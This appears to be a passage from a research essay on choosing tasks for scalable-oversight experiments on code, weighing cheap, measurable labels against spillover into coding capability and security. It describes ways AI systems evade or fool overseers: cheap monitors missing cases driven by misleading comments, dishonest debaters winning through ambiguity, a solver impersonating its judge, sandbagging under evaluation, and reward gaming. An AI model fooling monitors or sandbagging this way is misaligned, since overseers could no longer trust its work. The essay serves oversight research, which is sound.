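| Contest problem with many hidden tests | High if the instructions settle every tested case | Real if the overseer is short of time or skill |
| Patch to an existing project | Mixed, since tests can miss faults or reject good work | Real if the overseer doesn't have the official tests |
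| Large program with a fault that a known input exposes | High for that fault, unknown for the rest | Real, since nobody can read the whole program in time |
| Deciding whether a change was wise | Limited by disagreement among engineers | Real |

Large programs with a reproducible fault come closest to meeting both conditions. Experimenters could put the midnight bug into the hospital software, confirm that it suppresses the warning, and give an engineer a day to review the whole program. They would also have to check that engineers usually miss the bug without help. A debate experiment would also need a model that can persuade some judges to approve the faulty program. The NYU researchers did not have such a model.

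But the engineer would understand the midnight bug as soon as somebody pointed it out. This kind of task reproduces the problem of having too much to read, but not the one the NYU researchers wanted to study, in which the overseer can't follow the explanation. Today's models are far better at tracing code than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, so the NYU design may be worth trying again if researchers can get a model to argue seriously for the wrong answer.

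## How much oversight research on code speeds up coding models

If a critic could reliably find the midnight bug in the hospital software, the engineer would know to reject the program. A company could use the same critic to get better programs. It could train its coding model to write programs that the critic accepts, or leave the model as it is and have the critic choose or correct its programs before anyone sees them. It could also sell the critic as a code reviewer, which would help the people who build the next model.

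Measuring this spillover requires testing the *generator*, the model that writes the programs, but many studies report only how well the critic spots mistakes. Most of the studies that also test the generator come from researchers who simply wanted better coding models. Their results show how much a good critic can improve the generator, but not how much of that improvement is due to safety researchers.

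### Training a coding model on a critic's scores

When tests supply the training reward, they usually mark a program only as pass or fail. If a model writes eight programs for a problem and three pass, training makes those three more likely. But the tests can't show which of the three is best, or which of the five failures nearly worked. A critic can give different scores to programs that got the same test result.

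Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coding model and a critic together on the same programs. The critic predicts whether each program will pass and briefly diagnoses what is wrong with it. The training signal for program *i* is

*Ã*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *αρS*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is how far the program's test result is above the average for its group, and *S*ᵢ is the same for the critic's score, both in standard deviations. *α* is a fixed weight of 0.5. *ρ* is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for that problem, so the critic has little influence where the two don't agree. Here is an invented group of four programs, for which *ρ* is about 0.89.

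| Tests | Critic's score | Signal from tests alone | Signal with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Pass | 0.6 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Fail | 0.5 | −1 | −1.09 |
| Fail | 0.2 | −1 | −1.63 |

If all four programs had failed, there would be no ranking to compare with the critic's. The method should therefore help least on problems the model can't yet solve at all.

The coding model, Qwen3-8B, solved an average of 40.1% of problems on six benchmarks after training on example solutions, 44.9% after test-based training and 48.3% with the critic. Adding the critic removed about 6% of the failures that remained after test-based training. On real software issues, it raised the score from 14.6% to 18.3%. With the critic, the model also matched the final score of test-based training in about 40% fewer steps, although each step also included training the critic.

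Some of the gain came from using the critic after training. To answer a question, the system has the critic rank eight candidate programs and runs the top three. If all three fail, it sends the critic's comments back to the coding model for another round. With only one round, the average fell from 48.3% to 46.9%. When the critic was still used this way but had no influence on the coding model's training, the average fell to 45.2%, so most of the improvement depended on the training signal.

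Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a coding model with a critic instead of tests. They first ran ordinary test-based training and kept the programs that the model wrote. They used these to train the critic, a reward model that scores a program that passed every test above one that failed any. A new coding model then learned from those scores alone. Code that wouldn't parse received zero and everything else received more than zero, so the model couldn't get rewarded for plausible-looking text that wasn't a program.

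| Study | Coding model | Before | Tests alone | With a critic | Critic's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and He | Qwen3-8B | 40.1% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.0% | 37.0% | 38.6% | 11% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.8% | 39.1% | 43.4% | 37% |

Tests alone account for more than half of the improvement in every row. They also provided the labels for training both critics, so the critics extended the use of existing tests rather than replacing them. Zhu and colleagues' critic could also score problems that had no tests. When they increased the training set from 24,000 problems to 44,000, the 8B model's average rose by only about one more point, to 39.6%, although one might expect the critic to help most on problems without tests.

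Using a poor critic can be worse than using none. Two older reward models, used in the same way, brought the 8B model to 29.3% and 33.2%, below the 37.0% it reached with tests.

The same pattern appears with agents that repair real software. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave an agent 1 point for solving a task and added a critic's score between 0 and 1. A failed attempt earned only the critic's score, minus a penalty if the agent hadn't finished, so a failure could never earn more than a success. The agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. On four other benchmarks, the critic added between 1.5 and 2.5 points. With the critic's score as the only reward, the agent improved faster at first but did less well later in training.

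### Choosing and correcting programs

A critic can also improve a coding model's answers without changing the model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to write comments that a coding model uses to revise its program. The critic earned a reward when the revised program passed the tests. Once trained, it had to write its comments without seeing any test results.

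Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of a set of hard contest problems by itself, 11.8% after one round of comments from a trained critic, and 16.2% after five. One round from an untrained critic that could see the test results raised the score as much as one round from the trained critic. The trained critic was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, yet it also helped the stronger GPT-4o, whose score rose from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. On simple programming tasks, the trained critic made almost no difference to either model. On a set of recent contest problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%).

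Xie and colleagues explain these results with two probabilities. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before a revision, *r* the chance that a correct program is still correct afterwards, and *f* the chance that the revision fixes a wrong one. The share that is correct after the revision is

*p*′ = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In one simulation, a strong critic's revisions keep a correct program correct with probability *r* = 0.9 and fix an incorrect one with probability *f* = 0.3. If the share of correct programs starts at *p* = 0.1, one revision raises it to 0.36 and a second to about 0.52. With endless revisions, it would approach *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*), or 0.75. For a weaker critic, with *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.15, the limit is only 0.33, because the revisions keep breaking correct programs.

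Shum and colleagues had an agent try each task 32 times, then used their critic to pick the finished attempt it scored highest. This raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. These are the largest gains in any of these studies on real software. But 32 attempts cost far more than one, and the company has to pay for them again on every new task.

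A company without a trained critic could still spend that money in other ways. On the same 32 attempts, a method that writes and runs its own tests reached 54.6% and 67.6%, about seven points below the critic for each model. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a way to make repeated attempts that solved up to 22.6% more tasks than starting again each time, cost up to 9% less and needed no specialised reward model. *SWE-Master* (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a 32-billion-parameter coding agent to 61.4% in one attempt, then improved it further by using simulated checks to rank several attempts.

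### Better critics that don't produce better programs

An accurate critic may do little for the coding model, so critic accuracy, which is what most oversight studies report, may be a poor guide to spillover. Before the reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained their critic on example critiques. This raised its macro-F1 from 61.2% to 68.6%, almost as high as the final critic's 69.1%. Yet the coding model solved only 8.4% of the contest problems with its help, the same share as with an untrained critic. The partly trained critic's comments led the model to fix wrong programs in 3.5% of cases and break correct ones in 3.0%.

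Shum and colleagues were similarly surprised by two early critics. The critics looked equally good when used to choose between an agent's attempts, improving its score by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the researchers used them as training rewards, the agent improved steadily with one, but training collapsed with the other. The critic that failed was badly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. Choosing between attempts only requires the best one to get the highest score, but training uses every attempt's score, so inflated scores for bad work do much more damage in training. In a later comparison, an agent trained with a badly calibrated critic solved 15% of one benchmark, half as many tasks as an agent trained on tests alone.

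*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, January 2026) studied critics in more detail but did not measure a generator. Its critics, called verifiers, had to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, a task where guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The researchers trained the verifiers on programs by weak models, where the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests, and then made the task harder.

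| What the verifier had to judge | Largest verifier (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger models | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that passed 70–90% of their tests | 66.8% |

The modest drop on programs by stronger models is encouraging for oversight, since it suggests that a verifier can still check programs from a somewhat better generator. The result on nearly correct programs is less encouraging, because more of a coding model's mistakes are likely to be of this kind as it improves. A verifier that works well early in training may therefore become less useful later.

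Venkatkrishna and colleagues write that training a generator with each verifier would be the gold standard, but that it would have taken too much compute for the number of comparisons they wanted. They would have needed a separate coding model for every verifier, and scoring one program would have taken about 300 milliseconds. Checking a verifier's choice against the known answer took less than one millisecond. The 88% is therefore a result about verifiers, and nobody knows how many more problems a generator would solve after training with one.

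### The reviewer as a product

A code reviewer that a company sells or uses internally can speed up AI development without changing any model's training. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer has helped validate important experiments, prevented problems that would have blocked launches, and exposed inconsistencies in evaluation data that the company had trusted, but they do not estimate how much time this saved.

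How much time a code reviewer saves depends on where the delays are. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of which are spent on code review. A reviewer that halves the review time shortens the project to 95 days, making the team about 5% faster. If it also catches a bug that would have spoiled a month-long training run, it saves far more. But if the team spends most of its time waiting for computing power, finishing the review early may save nothing. As in the study of 718 firms, extra output in one part of a process doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process.

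Building a code-review product may also improve the coding model directly. OpenAI trains its reviewer as one of the tasks of Codex, so the same model learns to find bugs and to write programs. Some evidence suggests that learning to review code helps a model write it. *Critique-Coder* mixed ordinary test-based training with rewards for correctly judging whether a given solution was right, which improved both the accuracy and the quality of the model's code. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how well Codex would write code without its training as a reviewer.

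### Whether OpenAI's oversight work trained its reasoning models

People who worry about spillover sometimes suggest that OpenAI's oversight research helped produce its reasoning models. In 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had difficulty developing GPT-5 and that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help. Other accounts that year attributed part of OpenAI's progress to a "universal verifier", a model that checks and grades another model's answers, partly by looking things up. If those accounts are right, OpenAI was training models with something very like the overseer that safety researchers want to build.

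But the press reports were second-hand and short on technical detail, and some readers wondered whether the journalists had misunderstood the technique. Even an accurate description wouldn't show where the idea came from, because using one model to grade another is obvious enough that a team with no interest in oversight could have thought of it.

OpenAI links CriticGPT to the code reviewer, but not to the automated checks it uses when training coding models. So there is good evidence that oversight research contributed to a product, but no sound public evidence that it contributed to training the reasoning models.

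### What would have happened anyway

Researchers were training coding models with critics two years before OpenAI published CriticGPT. *CodeRL* (2022) trained a critic to predict whether a program would pass its tests, then used the predictions to reward the coding model for parts of a program as well as the whole. Saunders and colleagues published their work on critiques of summaries the same year.

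Companies have also kept working on the problem for their own reasons. Researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance, Intel and the Chinese video company Kuaishou contributed to studies in this section. Tests are often slow, incomplete or missing, so anyone who trains coding models has a reason to want a good critic. Most of these critics would probably exist even if every safety researcher had avoided code.

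Still, oversight research has had some influence. Xie and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a precedent for studying critics on code. They also describe their weak critic's success with GPT-4o as evidence for scalable oversight, although the measured result is that GPT-4o solved more contest problems. Although the citation doesn't prove that they would have done anything different without CriticGPT, it shows that people who want better coding models read this research and build on it.

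### Gain, chance and lead time

One way to combine these considerations is to estimate how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of a piece of oversight research:

time brought forward = gain × chance × lead time

The *gain* is how much faster AI research goes with the method than without it. The *chance* is the probability that nobody else would have found the method soon, and the *lead time* is how long everyone else would have taken to find it in that case. If the gain is 2% and the lead time is 300 days, AI research ends up six days ahead of where it would have been. If the chance is 50%, the expected speedup is three days.

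The benchmark results above don't measure how much faster AI research goes, so a three-point gain on a benchmark doesn't mean research is 3% faster. Programming is also only part of what AI researchers do. If it takes up 30% of their time and a better model makes that part 10% faster, research as a whole goes about 2.8% faster.

Two people could look at the same critic and put very different numbers into the formula. All of these are invented.

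| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the speed of AI research | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody else would have found it soon | 10% | 60% |
| Lead time | 180 days | 720 days |
| Time brought forward | About 2 hours | About 22 days |

Suppose both people think the better overseer is worth a week of lost time. Only the one with the low estimate would go ahead with the project. Their estimates differ by a factor of 240, although no single input differs by more than a factor of ten and none is obviously unreasonable.

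The comparison with a fixed week assumes that only safety researchers would have provided the better overseer. If others would have provided it too, the safety benefit shrinks along with the harm, as in the dispute over RLHF. The chance and the lead time can decide whether the project does more good than harm only if they differ between the method's two uses. For example, companies might soon have found a way to improve their coding models anyway, but would not have checked for sabotage.

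No public study appears to have measured any of the three inputs for a method that came out of oversight research. To measure the gain, a company would have to train two copies of a leading coding model, one with the new critic and one with the best critic it would otherwise have used, and compare how fast its researchers work with each. The training experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly compared a critic with tests alone, which probably overstates the critic's value to a company that already has one. The chance and the lead time depend on what would have happened without the research. The best available evidence about them is historical, such as the date of *CodeRL*, and it suggests low values for ordinary critics of code. No comparable record exists for methods designed to catch a model that is trying to deceive its overseer.

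### Bugs that an attacker can use

Oversight research on code also has a separate spillover into security, which can do harm even if AI research doesn't go any faster. A vulnerability is a bug that somebody can exploit, so a critic that is good at finding bugs will also find some vulnerabilities. If it reports that a certain request to the hospital software returns another patient's records, an attacker could use the same report that helps the engineer fix the bug.

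Whether a critic helps engineers more than attackers depends largely on when the engineers use it. If they use it before releasing the software and fix what it finds, an attacker with the same critic gains very little. But if the software already runs in 200 hospitals, a fix might take 60 days to reach them all. A better critic makes faults quicker to find but doesn't shorten that delay, so an attacker who finds a fault ten days after the developers do can still exploit it for up to 50 days in the hospitals waiting for the fix.

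Attackers can also tolerate more false alarms than developers can, since they need only one report to be right. Because OpenAI prefers few false alarms, its reviewer is somewhat less suited to a thorough search, but a user can instruct it to share as many findings as possible.

In 2024, CriticGPT's developers thought their critic was too weak to change the balance between attack and defence. That judgement doesn't extend to the agents of late 2026, which search whole codebases and test whether the possible flaws they find are real.

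In the formula above, a longer lead time increases the harm because AI research runs faster for longer, but in security a lead can prevent harm if defenders have it. Developers who get a new critic six months before attackers can use that time to repair their software, and each fault they fix makes the critic less useful to attackers. A researcher who publishes a bug-finding method to everyone at once gives defenders no such lead.

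## Ways to choose a task when measurability and spillover conflict

Researchers who want to limit these side effects can study a different task, or keep code and change how they use it. Both options have drawbacks, usually that scoring takes more effort or that the task is less like the work overseers will eventually have to judge.

### Seven tasks compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. Commercial value includes what a company could gain by using the oversight method to train or sell models.

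| Task | Cost of ground truth | Overseer's disadvantage | Commercial value | Likeness to fuzzy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Low | Real for most people | High | Low |
| Repository review | Medium to high | Real | Very high | Medium |
| Artificial programs | Very low | Partly artificial | Low | Low |
| Mathematics | Low for answers, high for written proofs | Real on hard problems | Medium | Low |
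| Hidden-text reading | Low | Artificial | Low | Low to medium |
| Expert answers with marked flaws | High | Real, but varies by field | Medium | Medium |
| Research planning | Very high | Real | Very high | It is fuzzy work |

Competitive programming problems come with tests written by contest organisers, and most people can't judge a hard solution in the time they have. Hardly anybody buys contest solutions, but companies train coding models on these problems, so they could use a critic that works on them. Unlike a fuzzy task, each problem comes with a definition of what a correct program must do.

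For repository review, the existing tests miss faults and sometimes reject good patches, so researchers may have to pay maintainers for better labels. The reviewer has more code than anyone could read, and companies already sell this kind of review. Deciding whether a change was wise takes some of the same judgement as fuzzy work.

A computer can generate any number of artificial programs and run them to get the correct outputs. The overseer is at a disadvantage only while the experimenters forbid running the programs. Nobody needs the outputs themselves, although a model that predicts them well may also write better programs.

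A numerical answer to a mathematics problem is easy to mark, but a specialist has to read a written proof unless it is in a language like Lean, which software can check. Most overseers can't solve hard mathematics problems. Better mathematical reasoning probably helps some AI research, though less directly than better code does. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, so mathematics is a poor guide to tasks where they can't agree.

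In hidden-text reading, a judge evaluates answers to questions about a short story without seeing the story. Someone has to write the questions only once, and the answer key settles even those that call for interpretation. Companies gain little from better verdicts on short stories. However, the judge would no longer need help if given the text.

Specialists have to spend time marking flaws in expert answers, and they disagree about some flaws, as they would on fuzzy tasks. The size of the overseer's disadvantage depends on the field. A method that finds errors in medical or legal advice would sell, but it would speed up AI research less than a coding method would.

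Research planning has no answer key, and the experts who might write one could share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues name generalisation and scalable oversight as the leading candidates for training agents to plan research reliably, so the other six tasks stand in for this one. Research planning also has high commercial value, because a model that does it well could speed up AI development at least as much as one that codes well. Moving from code to fuzzier work therefore doesn't necessarily reduce spillover. Experimenters have to create much of the overseer's difficulty in the two tasks with the least spillover, hidden-text reading and artificial programs.

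### Programs with misleading comments

PyINE shows how an artificial task can work. Suppose a function called `latest_dose` has a comment that says it returns the patient's most recent dose. Its only line is `return doses[0]`, which returns the oldest dose because the list runs from oldest to newest. For the doses 5, 10 and 20, someone who trusts the name and comment expects 20, but the function returns 5. The experimenters get the right answer by running the function.

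St-Charles and colleagues started from existing collections of programming problems and solutions. Language models then wrote altered versions by changing the comments, documentation and inactive tests. Some changes made it easier to read the code correctly, and others encouraged a wrong reading. Since the code behaves identically in every version, any difference in an overseer's performance must come from the surrounding text.

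Reinforcement learning made the model under oversight, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, much better at predicting what programs do, but misleading comments still led it to wrong answers. Its answers to the misleading versions were shorter than usual, and the correct ones tended to be longer than the incorrect ones, so it was probably settling on the suggested answer before working through the code.

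The researchers set the share of misleading programs so that about 80% of the model's answers were right, and they didn't tell the overseers what kind of mistake to expect. They scored each overseer by AUROC, the probability that it finds a randomly chosen wrong answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance. An invented case shows how a pooled score can hide the failure that matters. Say the model gives 200 wrong answers, 180 of them ordinary mistakes and 20 caused by misleading comments. If an overseer scores 0.85 on the ordinary mistakes and 0.4 on the others, measured against the same right answers, its pooled score is

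0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.805

which looks respectable even though the overseer is worse than chance on the 20 cases it was needed for.

This is a problem for a popular way to save money, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and sends suspicious cases to an expensive one. The cheap monitors in PyINE would often not have sent the misleading cases. Language-model judges and a simple form of debate performed more consistently across the versions, but they cost nearly as much to run as the overseen model, or more. In some debates the questioner agreed with a wrong answer almost at once. The best overseers were also unusually good at predicting what programs do themselves, which gives less reason to hope that a weaker system can supervise a stronger one.

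PyINE keeps code's main advantage, which is that labels cost almost nothing and never depend on anyone's opinion. It gives up realism, because an engineer who doubted the comment on `latest_dose` could run the function. The first release covers only programs that behave the same way every time, and its questions are only about their final outcome. I expect the mistake of believing a document's account of what it does to turn up in research reports too, but PyINE can't test that.

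The spillover looks small. The training made a model better at a coding skill, but stronger models could already predict programs more accurately, and the training method was standard.

### Experiments on a model, written as programs

Transluce proposes using code for a different purpose, to run experiments on a *subject model*, the model that somebody wants to oversee. The programs would change the subject model's input, internal activity or training, and then measure what it does.

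The program that tests whether a model does worse work when it thinks it is being evaluated covers one kind of task. A developer needs to start from the result and find the tasks that produce it. Transluce's method for training an assistant to do this has four steps.

1. Write the test so that it takes a description of some tasks as its input and reports whether the quality of the model's work differed.
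2. Run it on thousands of task descriptions and record the results.
3. Write out each record with the result first and the description second.
4. Train the assistant to predict the next item in the record, as language models ordinarily learn to predict text. It thereby learns to guess which tasks produce a given result.

A developer could then enter "the quality differed" and get back a description of tasks where the model probably underperforms. Anyone can check the suggestion by running the program on it.

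Transluce wants about 100,000 such programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion records. A model would write the programs from experiments described in machine-learning papers. If the model misreads a paper, the program still produces valid records, because a record only has to show what the program did. Badly chosen inputs are a bigger danger. If the task descriptions in training are unlike anything real users ask for, the assistant will learn to suggest unnatural situations. Transluce would start with individual tasks and about 10,000 records, and expand only if the early results were good. The proposal reports no results yet.

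The plan keeps automatic labels but uses questions much closer to fuzzy work, such as whether a model has a goal it wouldn't admit to. But as with the evaluation test, the labels depend on a second model's judgement. In the hidden-goal example, the second model decides whether the subject's replies advance a certain goal and whether the subject denies having it.

Transluce doesn't discuss spillover. A billion records of one model's behavior are less useful for training a model to write better code than a billion graded programs. But one question on Transluce's list is whether a model is trying to solve a task or only gaming its reward. A company that could find cases of gaming in its coding model would fix them, making the model safer and the product better.

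### Flaws that experts have marked

Hidden tests show that a program fails, but not whether the overseer understood why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each answer is labeled sound or flawed, and most of the flawed ones include a description or location of the error. Some errors were models' own mistakes, and experts or models added others on purpose.

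The coding set includes arguments about whether a program is correct, and some have the right conclusion but the wrong reason. For example, the stated reason for rejecting the hospital's dose-warning program might be that it confuses hours with minutes, when the real fault is how it handles midnight. The table shows how often the best model and a human expert identified what was actually wrong.

| What contained the error | Best model | Expert baseline |
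|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about programs that reached the right verdict | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The medical baseline comes from individual clinicians, and a panel would probably have done better. The experts' 26% is harder to interpret, because the arguments may have been too subtle for them, or skilled programmers may describe the same fault differently. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, and its decisions could also be wrong.

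Like inserted bugs, the dataset has the important advantage of giving overseers a known flaw to find, and it does this in subjects where nobody can run the answer. But it can't be renewed cheaply, because somebody has to pay for harder examples when models improve. Experts found 98% of the coding samples clear enough to use, but only 70% of the medical ones and 63% of the Lojban ones, so researchers in those two fields also pay for samples they discard. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that models already matched or beat their estimates of expert performance on most of the sets, and suggest using a weaker model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, as the judge.

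### Scoring whether honesty pays

A researcher can also keep an easy task and change the measurement. The benchmark from Sudhir and colleagues, for example, scores how much advantage a procedure gives to honesty. Their trial used grade-school mathematics and a version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge who heard no argument scored 1.24, about the same as a judge who heard a single speech (1.23). More rounds of debate made no clear difference, though the problems may be too simple to need them.

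This measurement suits the spillover problem because a better product doesn't automatically score higher. A search tool that makes honest and dishonest arguments equally convincing may be useful to a customer, but it scores zero. The benchmark also works on any task with one known right answer and a plausible wrong one, so researchers can avoid commercially valuable tasks. In principle it extends to graded answers, if somebody can supply the grades.

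This approach gives up evidence about models that have their own reasons to lie. The dishonest arguments came from models that had been told to argue for a particular answer, so the score is informative only if today's models imitate a dishonest one reasonably well. An average score can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that on nine questions the judge gives the honest argument 0.9 and the dishonest one 0.3, for a score of log 0.9 − log 0.3 ≈ 1.10 each. On the tenth, the judge gives them 0.4 and 0.8, for a score of about −0.69. The average is still 0.92, even if the tenth question was whether to approve a program with a back door. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should examine the worst scores as well.

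### Changing the experiment and keeping the code

Researchers who need code for its realism can still limit what their experiment contributes to coding models.

Researchers can measure the judge's gain separately from the generator's. The easier way is to let a coding model revise its programs with the critic's comments, and compare the result with revisions it makes alone with the same amount of computing. Hidden tests can then measure the spillover as easily as the judge's gain. This is an advantage of code, since nobody could measure either gain on research plans. However, the results of revision may not predict the results of training well. Shum and colleagues' two early critics looked equally good at choosing between attempts, but training worked with only one of them. Testing the training gain directly takes far more resources, and it means building the improved coding model that the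 researchers were worried about.

Another option is to keep the judge from running the program. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends hiding some of an agent's actions from the judge as a stand-in for human limits. A judge who can't run the code has to rely on arguments, as a judge of research plans would. A method developed this way is also less attractive to companies, whose reviewers can run the code. But the method may address a problem that exists only because of the ban. Experimenters should therefore also score a judge who is allowed to run the program, to see how much of the difficulty comes from the ban.

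Researchers can also evaluate a method without training a model. Where models can't yet carry out a procedure, UK AISI suggests having people do it. It cites human experiments at OpenAI, described by Barnes in 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. The experiments revealed a serious flaw in debate without producing a better model. But this approach misses whatever researchers would have learned from training. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the solver learned to impersonate its judge only after many rounds of reward.

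Withholding a method or delaying its publication harms science the most. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were able to report bugs in the study of misleading programs because they could examine its code. A delay also holds companies back for less time than it seems to. If researchers wait six months but a company would have found the method by itself in two, the delay holds that company back by two months and everyone who wanted the method for safety by up to six. Partial publication is usually better. Researchers can release the test programs and failure rates, which outsiders need to check the work, and withhold a trained critic, which a company could use immediately. Withholding makes the most sense for a critic that finds exploitable bugs, because defenders get a head start.

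### What funders and laboratories ask for

Public guidance from 2025 and 2026 has a lot to say about realism and measurement but very little about spillover.

UK AISI asks for a benchmark that scores models on research advice, with evidence that the scores are "uncorrelated from the broader progress driven by verifiable RL and compute scaling". A model shouldn't score higher merely because its developer trained it more on tasks with checkable answers or used more compute. Ren and colleagues applied a similar check to safety tests, but UK AISI wants it done before anyone adopts the benchmark. A low correlation isn't enough by itself, because random scores would have one too. UK AISI also asks for evidence that the benchmark is valid, and for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even do worse.

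Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) and published a guide to its 21 research areas. For experiments on whether models can sabotage their overseers, the guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) requires tasks similar to "economically (or otherwise) valuable tasks". For studies of models that fool human raters, it prefers settings like those in which companies train models. Neither set of criteria mentions spillover, and both favour the kind of task that raises concern about it. But elsewhere the guide excludes failures in which a model is merely confused, because Open Philanthropy expects these to disappear as models become more capable. By the same reasoning, an oversight researcher would study deliberate deception rather than everyday bugs.

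*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026) includes the research question of when oversight constrains the goals a model learns "rather than merely improving supervised-task performance". This is close to the distinction between safety and capability, but applicants don't have to meet it as a condition. Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals lists six considerations, including scientific quality, potential impact and cost, but not spillover. It does warn that benchmark proposals fail without a credible argument that the benchmark measures what it should.

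The laboratories give more practical reasons. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests starting with a reward known to be correct and studying what happens when the overseer's version of it contains systematic errors. Code suits this design because hidden tests can supply the correct reward and a few easy tests can supply the faulty one. OpenAI's Trębacz said in a talk that code review was a natural place for oversight because developers already use and trust it, but warned that relying on practical metrics could bias the work towards what the company can measure and away from the worst cases. Neither laboratory discusses spillover when explaining these choices.

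Familiarity also influences research agendas. Open Philanthropy's request says its list is biased towards areas its grant evaluators know. UK AISI says its agenda has many questions about debate and other oversight methods largely because its teams and collaborators have worked on them. A researcher shouldn't read either list as a considered judgment about which tasks are best.

### One choice from start to finish

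Suppose a small team has $10,000 and wants to know whether a critic helps people notice code that doesn't do what its comments claim. The hospital engineer could face this problem if a model wrote both the software and a reassuring explanation of it. The results below are invented.

The team rules out research planning because $10,000 could not buy an answer key for it. Repository review is realistic, but reliable labels would use up the budget, and the critic would be close to a commercial product. Labels for competitive programming are cheap, but the task mostly tests whether the critic can find everyday bugs, which companies already pay to find. The team also rules out reading tests because they contain no code. It chooses artificial programs with altered comments, which fit the question and can be labeled by running them. The team prepares 400 programs, half with accurate comments and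 half with false ones.

The team then checks whether the reviewers need help. In a pilot, programmers get ten minutes per program and may not run it. They miss more than half of the false comments, so the team goes ahead with the experiment. If they had caught nearly all of them, the team would have made the programs longer or dropped the design. In the experiment, different reviewers judge each program in three conditions. That takes 1,200 reviews, or 200 hours, and costs $6,000 at $30 an hour.

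| Reviewer | False comments accepted | Accurate comments accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the program alone | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 0.30 |
| Reads it with a critique | 60 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 0.55 |
| May run the program, no critique | 20 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 0.85 |

With the critic, reviewers accept half as many false comments but reject ten more good ones. Letting reviewers run the program helps much more, so the team can't recommend the critic for code that anyone can run in ten minutes. The result matters for code that nobody can run safely or completely, and perhaps for work that isn't code.

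To measure spillover, the team gives the same critic to a coding model that is revising its answers to 2,000 contest problems. The model solves 1,040 problems when it revises alone and 1,060 with the critic's comments. The gain is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three, so a gain of much more than four points is unlikely. With only 200 problems, the margin would have been about ten points, too wide to rule out much. Using tests to check the answers makes the larger sample practical.

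Next, the team tests the critic on about 200 answers from the surgery set in *FindTheFlaws*, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The judge identifies the marked flaw in 50% of the flawed answers without the critic and 52% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The team therefore has no evidence that the benefit extends beyond code, and it has to report this as prominently as the success.

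The decision to publish is easy here because the team trained nothing, the critic is an existing model with a page of instructions, and the measured gain to the coding model is small. Withholding the instructions would delay a company by perhaps a week and keep outsiders from checking the result. If the coding model had gained ten points, the team could have published the programs and the reviewers' scores first, and offered the instructions to other safety researchers on request.

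The team would choose differently if it wanted to know whether a model trained to satisfy the critic learns to write comments that fool it, because only an experiment with training can answer that. The team could train a model about the size of the one in PyINE, which companies' own coding models already far surpass, and keep running the programs to see when the critic's approval stops matching what the code does.
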